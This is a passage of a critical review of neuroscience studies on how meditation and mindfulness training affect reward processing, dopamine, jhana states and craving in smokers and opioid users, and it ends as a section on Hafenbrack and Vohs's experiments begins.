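Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. An active patch of brain draws in more oxygen-rich blood within a few seconds, and the scanner can locate the patch to within a few millimetres. But fMRI doesn't measure dopamine, and it can't show what the activity is for. Many of the findings concern the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine released by midbrain neurons. It includes the caudate, the putamen and the nucleus accumbens.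 Two areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are also relevant. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, responds to how much a person values something. The posterior insula, in a deep fold at the side of the brain, responds to sensations from inside the body, such as breathing.

### Waiting for a reward

Researchers usually study anticipation with the monetary incentive delay task. A cue shows how much money is at stake, the player waits, and when a target appears, the player must press a button quickly enough to win. The striatum typically becomes more active during the wait, whether people are trying to win money or avoid losing it, so its activity is not a simple measure of looking forward to something pleasant.

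Kirk, Brown and Downar (2015), in *Adaptive neural reward processing during anticipation and receipt of monetary rewards*, gave this task to 34 mindfulness meditators and 44 matched controls. While they waited, the meditators had less activity in the caudate than the controls and more in the posterior insula. The two groups performed equally well. Kirk, Brown and Downar conclude that meditators are less susceptible to monetary incentives.

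This conclusion is hard to assess because the meditators did as well on the task as the other participants. If they cared less about money, they might have been slower to press a button for it. Perhaps their drive was lower but pressing a button takes too little effort to reveal it, or perhaps the difference in the caudate had nothing to do with drive. Many versions of the task also adjust the time limit to each player's speed, so that everyone wins about equally often whatever their motivation. Nobody had scanned the meditators before they took up meditation, so the difference may have been there already, if people who find money less exciting are more likely to start meditating.

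A randomised trial can rule out that last possibility. In *The effects of an 8-week mindful eating intervention on anticipatory reward responses*, Janssen, Duif and colleagues (2023) recruited healthy adults in the Netherlands who wanted to change how they ate. About half took an eight-week mindful eating course that included meditation, exercises in noticing hunger and fullness, and a day of silence. The rest took a cooking and nutrition course that required the same amount of time and homework. Both groups had teachers, classmates and a reason to expect improvement, so a difference between them would point to something specific to mindfulness.

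Participants in the scanner saw cues for money (50 cents or 1 cent) or for a drink (a sip of a favourite high-calorie drink or of water). Janssen and colleagues expected mindful eating to weaken the striatum's response to the better prizes, but they found no effect there, even when they checked the caudate, putamen and nucleus accumbens separately. The only difference was in the midbrain, where the response to drink cues fell relative to the response to money cues after the mindful-eating course but not after the cooking course (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 1,000). Neither the change for drinks nor the change for money was significant by itself, so the course may have reduced the appeal of the drinks, increased the appeal of the money, or done a little of both.

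The participants' behaviour did not match the midbrain result. The two courses did not differ in how they affected people's speed at pressing the button, or how much people said they wanted and liked each prize. The mindful eaters also ate much as before. The people who had learned to cook lost about 2 centimetres from their waists, but this effect had disappeared a year later.

However, the trial was a weak test of mindfulness. The analysis included only 58 of the 92 people who entered the trial. The mindful eaters scored no higher on a mindfulness questionnaire after the course than before it, so they may not have learned much of what the course was meant to teach.

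In another trial, reported in *A Mindfulness-Based Intervention to Reduce Altered Brain Reward Function*, Beyer, Skumlien and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 49 people with moderate to severe cannabis use disorder to two weeks of mindfulness, relaxation or nothing. They found no effect in any of the reward regions they had chosen in advance, either while people waited for a possible reward or when they won one. A search of the whole brain found scattered changes, but some occurred in people who had received no training, so a second scan can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to meditation.

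Participants also practiced for only about 35 minutes in all, listening to a seven-minute mindfulness recording on about half of the days. They knew that the money they were playing for was virtual.

The evidence that meditators have a weaker striatal response when anticipating a reward comes from people who had already chosen to meditate. Two trials could have shown that meditation causes this difference, but neither did. Years of practice may weaken the response even if a few weeks do not, but the results would fit equally well if meditators had weaker responses before they started.

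### When the reward comes late

The example of juice that arrives 6 seconds after a light, but occasionally after 10, comes from *Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task* (Kirk and Montague, 2015). Kirk and Montague tested 28 meditators, mostly from a Zen centre in the southwestern United States, and 30 controls of similar age, education, income and mood. The meditators had practised for ten years on average. Each person lay in a scanner while a pump delivered small squirts of fruit juice. The first two runs contained 45 ordinary trials, enough for participants to learn the timing. In each of the next two runs, the juice came 4 seconds late on 6 of the 18 trials.

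In the controls, the putamen on both sides of the brain responded when the juice failed to arrive on time and again when it arrived late. In the meditators, these responses were too weak to detect at the usual thresholds. A signal detectable in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, so Kirk and Montague also compared them directly. The difference in the left putamen had a z-score of 2.42 for the late juice and 2.28 for the missing juice.

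A z-score measures a difference in units of the noise expected by chance. A score of 2.42 or more in a given direction comes up by chance about 8 times in 1,000 comparisons. A brain scan involves tens of thousands of comparisons, so hundreds of places would reach that score by luck. The result counts as significant only because Kirk and Montague restricted the test to small spheres in the putamen, where an earlier study had found prediction-error signals. They chose this area in advance, so the procedure is legitimate, but the evidence is modest.

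In the first run, when everyone was still learning the timing, the putamen responded to the juice about equally in both groups. Participants said afterwards that they had enjoyed it. Kirk and Montague infer that the meditators' reward systems weren't simply less responsive, and that the groups differed only once participants had expectations that could be violated. Their whole-brain comparison of the first run used such a strict threshold that it would have missed a difference as small as the later one, but the average responses in the putamen also looked similar.

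*Short-term mindfulness practice attenuates reward prediction errors signals in the brain* (Kirk, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2019) tested whether meditation causes the difference by repeating the experiment with 55 people who had not trained in meditation. The researchers randomly assigned 17 to an eight-week mindfulness course and 18 to a control course of the same length. The other 20 were only told, just before the scan, to focus on their breathing.

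Late juice produced less extra activity in the left putamen after the mindfulness course than after the control course, and this time the difference remained significant after correction for the whole brain. People who had received only the breathing instruction still responded to the late juice, so briefly attending to the breath doesn't seem to be enough to reduce the response. The results for missing juice were in the same direction but were not significant after correction. Kirk and colleagues scanned these groups only after the training because they worried that repeating the task would weaken the responses. The groups probably started out alike because people were assigned at random, but with fewer than 20 people in each course this is far from certain.

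During the experiment, the response to the light changed as expected when people learn that a light predicts juice, and it changed equally in all three groups. Mindfulness training therefore appears to have weakened the prediction error signal without impairing learning. In the standard account, people learn from this signal. If they learn equally well when it is weaker, some of the brain's reaction to reward may be unnecessary for learning, and a person could lose it without becoming less intelligent.

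The order of events suggests a simpler explanation. People learned the timing in the early runs, and Kirk and Montague found that the meditators' response to juice was normal in the first run. The weaker signals appeared later, when little was left to learn, so the meditators may have learned with a teaching signal of normal strength. A better test would move the juice to 10 seconds on every trial and measure how quickly each group adjusted.

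The results are also hard to reconcile with normal learning. Kirk and colleagues report that in the mindfulness group, the putamen's response to on-time juice did not fade with repetition, and its response to late juice was no larger than its response to on-time juice. The table shows what the prediction-error formula implies for three imaginary learners, with the juice assigned a value of 1.

| Learner | Error at the light | Error at on-time juice | Error at late juice |
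|---|---|---|---|
| Fully expects juice at 6 seconds, then gives up | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Barely expects juice (0.2), then gives up | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Fully expects juice and keeps waiting for it | +1 | 0 | 0 |

None of them matches the mindfulness group. The group's normal response to the light suggests a full expectation of juice, but its lasting response to on-time juice suggests a weak one. Kirk and colleagues propose that mindfulness leaves several predictions open at once, so that none is strong enough to cause a prediction error when it fails. Alternatively, part of the signal may not have been a prediction error, since the putamen also helps control movement and everyone had to swallow.

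Kirk and colleagues also scanned a separate set of people before and after either mindfulness training or a control course. In the scanner, players saw a card numbered from 1 to 9 and bet a dollar on whether the next, numbered from 0 to 10, would be higher or lower. After a 4, for example, "higher" should win 60% of the time. Before training, activity in the left putamen tracked the odds of winning in both groups. Afterwards, it still did in the control group, but the link was no longer detectable in the 24 people who had learned mindfulness. Kirk and colleagues give the size of the control group as 18 in one place and 21 in another.

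Kirk and colleagues measured the signal when the first card appeared. Players then knew their chances but not whether they had won, so the signal is slightly different from surprise at a result. The researchers had also rigged the game so that everyone won half the time. With fair cards, someone who always followed the odds would win about 72% of the time, so by the second scan an alert player had reason to stop trusting the cards.

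Even if all these findings hold up, they can't show that a person's intelligence survives a weaker response to reward. In the juice task, participants had no decisions to make or problems to solve, and the only evidence that they had learned anything was brain activity. Rats can learn that a cue predicts a taste, and a person could learn this perfectly and still be unable to plan a journey or notice a flaw in an argument. The card game did involve choices, but they required little more than seeing whether a number was above or below 5.

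### Learning from wins and losses

In *Meditation experience predicts negative reinforcement learning*, Knytl and Opitz (2018) showed 35 participants pairs of Japanese characters, and the participants had to work out by trial and error which one in each pair was better. Choosing the best character won 10 points on 80% of trials and lost 10 on the rest, while choosing the worst won on 20%. Later, the participants chose between characters in new pairs without feedback, which showed whether they had learned to pick the best character, to avoid the worst, or both.

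During the learning phase, electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). About a quarter of a second after feedback, the voltage at the front of the head is lower for negative feedback than for positive. Many researchers think this difference reflects dopamine signals reaching the anterior cingulate cortex, an area that monitors mistakes. In the table, experienced meditators are those who had practised more than half an hour a week for at least four years.

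| Group | Gap between bad and good news (microvolts) | Picked the best character | Avoided the worst character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 non-meditators | −4.07 | 53% | 64% |
| 12 novices | −2.70 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 experienced meditators | −1.14 | 60% | 55% |

The difference between the brain's responses to bad and good news was less than a third as large in experienced meditators as in non-meditators. But the groups learned about equally well overall, averaging 58.5%, 59% and 57.5% across the last two columns. This is better evidence than the juice experiments because these people had to use what they learned.

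However, the more years people had meditated, the worse they were at avoiding the worst character. They were also slightly better at picking the best one, but that improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. The two effects roughly cancelled out in this game, but they wouldn't everywhere. Someone whose work depends on heeding warnings, such as a pilot or an anaesthetist, might lose more by reacting less to bad news than they gain by learning a little better from good news.

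The task was also so hard that everyone scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, which leaves little room for differences in ability to show. And the meditators had chosen to meditate, so the study can't establish that practice changed how they learned.

### Having the reward

Meditators' brains seem to respond to rewards differently rather than less. In Kirk, Brown and Downar's money task, winning activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex less in meditators than in controls. But when Kirk and Montague gave people juice, the right posterior insula was more active in the meditators, whether the juice came on time or late. Kirk and colleagues saw the same increase after the eight-week mindfulness course.

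Kirk and Montague also describe an earlier randomised trial of mindfulness training. After the training, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was lower when people judged the value of rewards, and activity in a part of the insula further forward now rose with how much they preferred something. The insula responds to bodily sensation, so the trained participants may have been paying more attention to how the juice tasted and felt, and less to what it was worth to them.

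It is unclear whether the participants wanted the juice less but liked it just as much, in Berridge's sense of the terms, because nobody asked them to rate each mouthful. A stronger response in the insula could mean that they noticed the juice more without enjoying it more. Janssen and colleagues did collect ratings and found that mindful eating changed neither wanting nor liking. It also had no effect on the brain's response to winning, but their participants received the drinks and money only after the scan, so they had no taste to attend to when they won.

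Ulrich Kirk led or co-led every study described here in which meditators or newly trained people responded less when juice was late or more when it arrived. The EEG results come from a different laboratory and are consistent with a weaker reaction to outcomes, but they involve a different task and signal.

### Pleasure without an outside reward

Jhana practitioners report intense pleasure without juice, money or any other external reward. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) scanned a 53-year-old man who had practised for about 6,000 hours over 17 years. He rested, concentrated on his breath, and then went through the second to fifth jhanas, spending about two minutes in each. The researchers left out the first jhana because it made his head move too much for the scanner.

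The man compared the second jhana to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he most wanted. As he entered it, activity in his nucleus accumbens rose steeply. In the third jhana, which he likened to the bliss after sex, activity fell almost to its resting level, and in the fifth it was below that level. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, which usually becomes more active as people find a smell, taste or piece of music more pleasant, was most active in the fourth jhana. Meditators describe that state as profoundly peaceful and less joyful than the earlier ones. So neither region's activity simply tracked the joy that meditators report.

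Hagerty and colleagues ruled out some ordinary explanations for the second jhana. If the man had been rocking gently or picturing a happy memory, brain areas for movement or vision should have become more active, but they became less active. Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose only moderately, although the man reported extreme pleasure. The researchers suggest that a modest reward signal feels stronger when much of the cortex is quiet, just as a whisper is easier to hear in a silent room.

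These results come from one man in one session. He went through the jhanas in a fixed order, so anything else that changed gradually, including the scanner's own signal, could look like an effect of deeper meditation. Hagerty and colleagues also acknowledge that a distraction may have caused the unusual activity in the fourth jhana.

The nucleus accumbens responds to the brain's own opioids as well as to dopamine, and fMRI can't distinguish between the two. Kjaer, Bertelsen and colleagues looked for dopamine more directly in *Increased dopamine tone during meditation-induced change of consciousness* (2002). They injected volunteers with raclopride, a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so less of it binds when more dopamine is present. Each volunteer had one scan while listening to speech and another during yoga nidra, a practice in which people usually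 lie on their backs and follow spoken instructions to relax deeply while staying aware.

Kjaer and colleagues measured a 7.9% fall in tracer binding in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, during the meditation. From this they estimated a 65% rise in dopamine release, assuming that every 1% fall in binding means about 8% more dopamine. If the true ratio were half that, the rise would be about 33%.

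All the volunteers reported less desire to act, and they felt no more gratified than when they were listening to speech. Dopamine appeared to rise while readiness to act fell and pleasure stayed the same, which is hard to explain if dopamine is a simple measure of drive. One explanation may be that the tracer reflects average dopamine over many minutes, whereas reward cues motivate people through brief surges. The background level could rise while the surges shrink. However, people lying still and following instructions to relax would probably report less desire to act whatever their dopamine was doing. The experiment also can't show whether the volunteers could have reasoned normally, because they had nothing to work out while they lay there.

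Knytl and Opitz suggest that regular meditation permanently raises the background level of dopamine. A high background level would mask the brief dips in dopamine that follow negative feedback, which would explain why their meditators learned less from it. But they also cite contrary evidence from another research group, which counted how often people blink at rest because infrequent blinking tends to go with low dopamine. The 27 experienced meditators in that study blinked less often than the 118 non-meditators, and an eight-week mindfulness course had no effect on blinking. Knytl and Opitz reply that meditators' dopamine may be low at rest and higher when they are working on a task. That is possible, but neither group measured dopamine itself.

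### What a map of the brain can show about jhana

In November 2025, Yang, Potash and colleagues published a larger study of jhana, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*. They scanned 20 practitioners going through all eight jhanas. The practitioners averaged 17 years and about 20,500 hours of meditation. The 7-tesla scanner had a magnet more than four times as strong as the one Hagerty and colleagues used, which gives much finer detail. For comparison, the same people recalled the events of the past week and counted down from 10,000 in fives.

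Yang and colleagues measured how closely activity in each tiny cube of brain tissue rises and falls in step with activity in the cubes around it. During the jhanas, this synchrony was lower in the orbitofrontal cortex, other frontal areas and the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. It was higher in areas at the back of the brain that handle vision and other senses. The orbitofrontal result does not necessarily contradict the earlier case, in which orbitofrontal activity went up. Yang and colleagues treat synchrony as an index of activity, but neighboring tissue can fall out of step without becoming less active. The comparison conditions also differed, since the earlier study compared the man's meditation with rest.

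The study gives a reason to be careful with single cases. Yang and colleagues had previously scanned one jhana practitioner and found that certain cortex-wide patterns of activity grew stronger. In the group of 20, similar patterns mostly grew weaker. The researchers suggest that the first result may have been peculiar to that person, but averaging across people may also have hidden what happened in some of them.

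To interpret the practitioners' brain maps, Yang and colleagues compared them with Neurosynth, a database that links patterns of brain activity to the topics of earlier studies. The jhana maps resembled those from studies of attention and planning, but not those from studies of emotion, fear, memories of one's own life and eating. Yang and colleagues conclude that jhana strengthens attention, quietens emotion and thoughts about the self, and reverses patterns that other researchers have found in depression, anxiety and craving.

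This kind of inference, from brain activity back to a mental function, is unreliable because most brain areas do many things. Suppose an area is active in 80% of studies of planning and 40% of all other studies, and one study in ten is about planning. Among 1,000 studies, the area would be active in 80 of the 100 on planning and 360 of the 900 on other things. Only 80 of the 440 studies in which it was active, or 18%, would be about planning.

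The jhana results show the problem with inferring mental states from brain activity. Planning came out as one of the functions most like jhana, yet practitioners describe their inner speech fading away. Eating came out as one of the least like it, but that doesn't show that the meditators had lost their appetite. Yang and colleagues did not measure craving. They did give the practitioners 16 tests of memory, attention, reasoning and other abilities, but not during jhana, so the scores can't show how well anyone thinks in that state. Inferring a weaker interest in money from a quieter caudate has the same problem, and the inference would be much stronger if the same people had also turned down paid work.

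### Is jhana addictive?

Practitioners say that jhana isn't addictive, even though it feels better than sex, is free and is available at will. Hagerty and colleagues compare it with drugs that act on the same reward system. Drug users often need larger doses over time to feel the same pleasure, and suffer when they stop. Jhana practitioners report that they reach the same state faster and with less effort over the years, and Hagerty and colleagues had found no reports of withdrawal.

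Unlike people with a growing drug habit, jhana practitioners also routinely move on from the most intense physical pleasure, which comes in the first jhana, to the contentment of the third and the calm of the fourth. Someone caught in the escalating pursuit of reward that Schultz describes would likely stay in the first jhana and try to intensify it.

These points suggest that jhana differs from cocaine, but they rest on practitioners' reports. Practitioners may learn to enter a jhana more easily and still get less pleasure from it over time. To test for tolerance, a researcher would have to find out whether the same jhana gives as much pleasure after a thousand repetitions as it did at first. Committed practitioners may also report no withdrawal because they seldom stop meditating. Hagerty and colleagues raise the possibility that the low activity in the fifth jhana is a form of short-term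 tolerance, in which the reward system has temporarily depleted its neurotransmitters.

Pleasure may be the wrong thing to measure, because a compulsion can develop without extra enjoyment, as apparently happens in some Parkinson's patients. If jhana were addictive in this way, the sight of a meditation cushion might trigger a surge of wanting, and people might keep practising even when they lost their jobs or marriages because of it. Researchers could test both predictions without a brain scanner.

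Hagerty and colleagues also worry that an animal that could give itself pleasure at will might stop looking for food or mates, and would soon die out. A person with the same ability might lose the desire to study or to work towards distant goals. That person could look just like someone whose craving had faded, since both would be content to sit quietly and neither would chase money or praise. But the first would still be seeking reward, having found a way to get it without doing anything in the world. If illness or a noisy neighbour made jhana impossible for a few months, the first would probably start looking for pleasure elsewhere, and the second would not.

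## When mindfulness training weakens craving

One way to test whether someone still craves a pleasure is to take it away, and people giving up a drug try to go without it every day. Their cravings are strong, they can rate them as they happen, and researchers can use a breath test to check whether smokers have smoked. Several research groups have taught mindfulness to people who were quitting and compared them with people who had a different treatment.

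### The craving loop

Addiction researchers often describe a habit such as smoking as a loop. Suppose a smoker's boss shouts at him. The shouting is a cue that produces an unpleasant feeling, the feeling sets off a craving, and he smokes. He feels better for a few minutes, and this relief strengthens his memory that smoking helps, so the next bad moment at work brings on the craving more easily. Pleasant feelings can also start the loop, as when someone wants a cigarette after a good meal. Smoking also creates its own cue, because nicotine withdrawal is unpleasant and another cigarette ends it.

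Early Buddhist texts describe a similar sequence, in which a sight, sound or thought produces a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, the feeling leads to craving, and the craving leads to action. On this account, the place to break the sequence is between feeling and craving. A person who pays close attention is supposed to discover that an unpleasant feeling and the urge to escape it are separate, and that the urge doesn't have to follow.

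Many treatments try to work around the loop. A smoker may learn to avoid certain places, eat carrot sticks or think about something else, but cues are everywhere and substitutes are not always available. In mindfulness training, the smoker notices what the craving feels like in the body and waits. If it passes without a cigarette, the relief does not reinforce smoking, and the smoker learns that cravings end without being satisfied.

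Close attention might also change how much a person values smoking. Ludwig, Brown and Brewer (2020) propose that awareness of what an unhealthy habit is like can lower its learned value, so that people change without forcing themselves. The prediction-error formula shows how this could work. Suppose smoking has a learned value of 1, but a smoker who pays attention finds a cigarette worth only 0.2. The error is −0.8. If the smoker corrects a tenth of the error each time, the value falls to 0.92 after one cigarette and about 0.48 after ten. A smoker who barely notices the cigarette may never make the correction.

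If the treatment works this way, it relies on reward learning rather than switching it off. That is hard to reconcile with Knytl and Opitz's finding that experienced meditators learned less from bad results. Both could be true if a few weeks of paying attention to cigarettes makes the disappointment of smoking more noticeable, while years of practice soften people's reactions to bad results in general.

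### Weaker craving, or craving without smoking

Mindfulness training could help a smoker by weakening the craving, or by leaving it as strong as before but stopping it from leading to a cigarette. Researchers call the second effect *decoupling*. In the earlier example, where craving adds 3 to the value of smoking, training could shrink the 3, or the smoker could feel the whole craving and choose as if it weren't there.

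Mindfulness training removes a source of drive from a person's experience only if it weakens craving. If it instead decouples craving from action, the person still feels the craving but doesn't act on it, as a dieter can be hungry and not eat.

Researchers usually look for decoupling by measuring the correlation between craving and smoking. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means there is no such trend. But a low correlation doesn't show that people have gained control. The table gives the cigarettes smoked per day by four imaginary people.

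| Craving, out of 10 | Before training | After, if they resist their urges | After, if they smoke from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 13 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both "after" columns, craving has stopped predicting smoking. In one of them, the four people together smoke as much as they ever did.

Mindful attention may weaken the link between other motives and behaviour too. Papies and colleagues (2015), in *The benefits of simply observing*, started from the idea that people who see something attractive imagine enjoying it, and that motivation makes this imagined reward more vivid. When they asked people to observe such reactions as passing mental events, motivation had less influence on behaviour. This matters beyond addiction because a technique that weakens the influence of any motive could also weaken useful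 ones, unless people choose when to apply it.

### Trials with smokers

*Mindfulness training for smoking cessation* (Brewer, Mallik and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned 88 adults who smoked about 20 cigarettes a day to mindfulness training or to Freedom From Smoking, a standard course from the American Lung Association. Each course had eight group sessions over four weeks, with a quit date halfway through. The mindfulness group learned to recognise a craving, accept it, investigate how it felt and note the sensations as they arose. The standard course covered smoking triggers, relaxation, social support and ways to avoid relapse.

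Seventeen weeks after the courses began, 31% of the mindfulness group (9 of 29 people) and 6% of the other group (2 of 32) had not smoked for a week. The researchers checked participants' reports with a breath test for carbon monoxide. Counting everyone who never started or dropped out as still smoking lowers the figures to 22% and 4%, which is still a large difference.

Part of that difference comes from how badly the comparison group did. Brewer and colleagues cite a success rate of 11% for people who quit on their own. They had shortened the standard course from eight weeks to four, and they neither encouraged nor discouraged medication, which such courses usually recommend. They had also shortened the mindfulness course, but its only teacher had more than 13 years of training, so the teacher may have mattered as much as the method.

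People in the mindfulness group who meditated more at home also smoked less. Brewer and colleagues found no such link in the standard course, and argue that motivation to quit therefore can't explain the link in the mindfulness group. But people in the standard course did their formal practice only 1.5 days a week, and few of them quit, so a link would have been hard to detect. People who were already succeeding at quitting may also have found it easier to meditate.

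In a follow-up, Elwafi, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2013) examined craving in 33 people from the mindfulness group. The correlation between craving and cigarettes smoked fell from 0.58 before training to 0.13 after four weeks. Squaring these figures shows that the share of variation in smoking associated with craving fell from about 34% to under 2%. At the end of the course, people who had quit reported about as much craving as people who were still smoking. The quitters' craving faded later, so they seem to have stopped smoking while they still wanted to smoke.

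This is the pattern decoupling would produce, but the analysis had no comparison group. Anyone who has just quit, by whatever method, is likely to crave cigarettes for a while without smoking, so the correlation might have fallen in the standard course as well. The estimates are also imprecise, because there were only 33 people. For the measured correlation of 0.13, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.45, which overlaps with the range for the earlier figure, starting at 0.3.

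Garrison, Pal and colleagues (2018), in *Craving to Quit*, ran a larger trial with a comparison group. Of the 325 smokers who started, 143 used a mindfulness app and reported their craving, smoking and mindfulness by phone during their daily lives. The other 182 only made the reports. After six months, 9.8% of the app group and 12.1% of the comparison group had stopped smoking, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

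Craving became weaker and less frequent in both groups, even though the comparison group had no meditation lessons, so the decline can't be attributed to the mindfulness lessons. However, frequent questions about craving may themselves teach people to notice it, and mindfulness scores rose in both groups.

Craving predicted smoking less closely among app users than in the other group, and less closely still among those who completed more of the course. The difference between the groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and craving still predicted smoking to some extent in both. The weaker link also didn't lead more people to quit. Garrison and colleagues suggest that it may help in the longer term, but it may also do a smoker no good, as in the table's last column.

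Brewer and colleagues' trial had a teacher, group meetings and a weaker comparison course, all of which the app trial lacked. Any of these could explain the different results. *Effect of a mindfulness training app on a cigarette quit attempt* describes the earlier evidence as favourable for cutting down on cigarettes and mixed for stopping.

*Mindfulness, Acceptance and Defusion Strategies in Smokers* reviews laboratory studies, which offer tighter comparisons over shorter periods. In one, Ruscio and colleagues gave 44 smokers 20 minutes a day of either mindfulness or sham meditation and told them to smoke as much or as little as they liked. After two weeks the mindfulness group was smoking less, but its craving was no lower. Because the other group also thought it was meditating, expectation is less likely to explain the result than in most trials. In another, Rogojanski and colleagues taught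 61 smokers either to observe their urges or to suppress them. A week later the groups didn't differ in craving or smoking, though those who observed their urges were in a better mood.

### Alcohol, other drugs and other treatments

Trials with other drugs also point to both weaker craving and decoupling. Witkiewitz and Bowen (2010) studied people after either conventional addiction treatment or a mindfulness course for preventing relapse. After conventional treatment, people with more symptoms of depression craved more, and those who craved more used more drugs or alcohol. After the mindfulness course, craving did not link depression to drug or alcohol use. This is better evidence of decoupling than the study of 33 smokers because it includes a comparison group.

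The review *Mindfulness-based treatment of addiction* describes a large trial in which a fall in craving statistically accounted for the effect of mindfulness on quitting smoking. Such an analysis can't fully settle whether the fall in craving came before quitting, since craving also tends to fade once people have stopped smoking for a while. In other trials in the review, mindfulness reduced how strongly opioid cues drew patients' attention and how much they craved opioids on seeing them.

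Like meditation, exercise can weaken craving. *Long-Term Exercise Interventions for Reducing Drug Craving* combined 11 studies with 636 participants and found that exercise reduced drug craving by 0.74 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who exercised craved less than about 77% of those who didn't. Few people would take this as evidence of how intelligence works without drive, and the same change after meditation is no better evidence.

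Craving and drug use also usually change together during treatment. In cue exposure therapy, patients face reminders of the drug, such as the smell of beer, without using it. *The efficacy of conventional and technology assisted cue exposure therapy* identified eight studies that tracked changes in both craving and consumption. Both fell in seven of them, and only consumption fell in the eighth, a study of nicotine.

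### Opioids and ordinary pleasures

Long-term opioid use may leave people less able to enjoy ordinary things, such as food or company. Mindfulness-Oriented Recovery Enhancement (MORE), a course that the social work researcher Eric Garland has tested in several trials, is designed to reverse this. According to *Mindfulness-induced endogenous theta stimulation occasions self-transcendence and inhibits addictive behavior*, participants learn to meditate, to find meaning in adversity and to savour pleasant experiences. Before deciding whether to take an opioid, they practise mindful breathing and ask themselves whether they want it to relieve pain or to satisfy a craving.

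*Mindfulness-Oriented Recovery Enhancement vs Supportive Group Therapy for Co-occurring Opioid Misuse* (Garland, Hanley and colleagues, 2022) compared the mindfulness programme (MORE) with supportive group therapy in patients who had chronic pain and were misusing their opioids. Both groups therefore had a therapist and regular company. *The Impact of Nonpharmacological Interventions on Opioid Use for Chronic Noncancer Pain*, which reviews three trials of MORE, reports that about 45% of the MORE group stopped misusing opioids and that the MORE group's pain improved more than the comparison group's. In a 2024 trial with serving and former military personnel, opioid use fell by 20.7% with MORE and 3.9% with supportive therapy.

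MORE also appears to strengthen responses to other rewards. Garland, Fix and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness-Oriented Recovery Enhancement remediates anhedonia in chronic opioid use*, attribute the recovery of pleasure to stronger bodily and brain responses while patients savoured natural rewards. *Understanding and restoring dopaminergic function in fibromyalgia patients* describes two such responses, the late positive potential (an EEG signal that is usually larger when people see something emotionally significant) and activity in circuits linking the cortex and the striatum.

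The patients wanted opioids less and responded more to natural rewards, which is nearly the opposite of what a general loss of drive would produce. But because MORE teaches savouring and new ways of thinking about hardship alongside meditation, the trials can't show how much mindfulness contributed to either change.

### How far to trust the ratings

A breath test can check whether someone has smoked, but there is no comparable test for craving. Researchers have to ask participants to rate it, and participants know which treatment they have had. After four weeks of learning to regard cravings as passing sensations, someone may also rate an equally strong craving lower than before.

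Two recent meta-analyses show how common such problems are in trials of mindfulness and related therapies. They cover chronic pain rather than craving, but the opioid trials also studied pain patients. *Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* rated 53 of 60 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because of how researchers measured the results. The comparison groups included ordinary care, education, other psychological treatments and waiting lists, which can't isolate the effect of mindfulness.

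*The Effects of Mindfulness‐Based Programs on Pain‐Related Cognitions* reviewed 51 trials. None hid the treatment assignment from participants or teachers, which is hard to do with meditation. Less excusably, only 24 gave enough detail for readers to be confident that staff couldn't predict which group the next person would join. The opioid trials, which gave the comparison group its own therapy, and the smoking trials, which tested people's breath, are better than much of this literature. Their findings on drug use deserve more confidence than their findings on craving.

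### A goal the patients already had

Even if the ratings are accurate and mindfulness does weaken craving, that doesn't show that these people lost their drive. Brewer and colleagues' participants wanted to stop smoking and had tried about five times on average. On the quit date, the teacher explained how cravings get in the way of long-term goals and offered mindfulness as a way back to those goals. Soares judges goal-directedness by whether an agent returns to its target after setbacks. By that standard, a smoker who succeeds at the sixth attempt has become more goal-directed.

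The treatment also took effort. People who started the mindfulness course attended an average of 6.7 of the eight sessions and practised formally 4.6 days a week. Thirteen weeks after it ended, those still in contact reported practising 2.6 days a week, for 27 minutes a day. Someone whose drive had collapsed would be unlikely to keep practising unprompted.

These trials hardly measured general cognition. Brewer and colleagues measured abstinence and cigarettes per day, but gave no test of memory, reasoning or planning. Garrison and colleagues' main results concern smoking, craving and mindfulness, and those of the MORE trials concern opioids, pain and positive emotion. The tests of attention to opioid cues measure where people look or how quickly they react, not whether they can solve an unfamiliar problem. Just over half of Brewer and colleagues' participants were unemployed at the start,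 but the outcomes didn't include whether they found work, which would have been a rough but useful sign of how they managed a long-horizon task.

These measurements also don't cover drive as a whole. A person who stops craving cigarettes may want food, money and praise as much as before, or even more, as the results from MORE suggest. The trials support a narrower claim, that one craving can fade or lose its influence while the person keeps pursuing a goal it had obstructed. That fits the model in which craving disappears and the strength of choice doesn't change. It doesn't support the idea that people stay capable when all their motives weaken, and it can't confirm that some practitioners lose craving for good.

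A smoking trial could come closer to testing temporary separation if researchers also measured, before and after training, how well people in both groups reason and how hard they will work for something unrelated to smoking. The later measurements would have to wait until withdrawal had passed, because it can make concentration difficult. If effort fell but reasoning did not, cognition would have continued with less drive. If effort stayed the same while the craving for cigarettes faded, the training would have removed an obstacle without reducing the rest of the person's drive.

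## Motivation and performance after meditation

Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018), in *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, ran this kind of test on people who weren't giving anything up. In three of their five experiments, they asked people who had just meditated how much they wanted to do a task, then had them do it.

The researchers had reason to expect meditation to lower motivation, because mindfulness encourages people to accept things as they are, while motivation depends on wanting the future to be different. The paper opens with a remark by Kenneth Folk, an American meditation teacher, who likens being mindful to being a dog, "dumb and happy" and not motivated.

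### Five experiments

In the first experiment, 109 American adults recruited online listened to a 15-minute recording. Some heard a guided breathing meditation, while the others heard the same speaker repeatedly tell them to think of whatever came to mind. Everyone then learned that they would soon have to solve ten extremely difficult anagrams. They rated their motivation from 1 to 5 and said how many minutes, up to 20, they were willing to spend on them.

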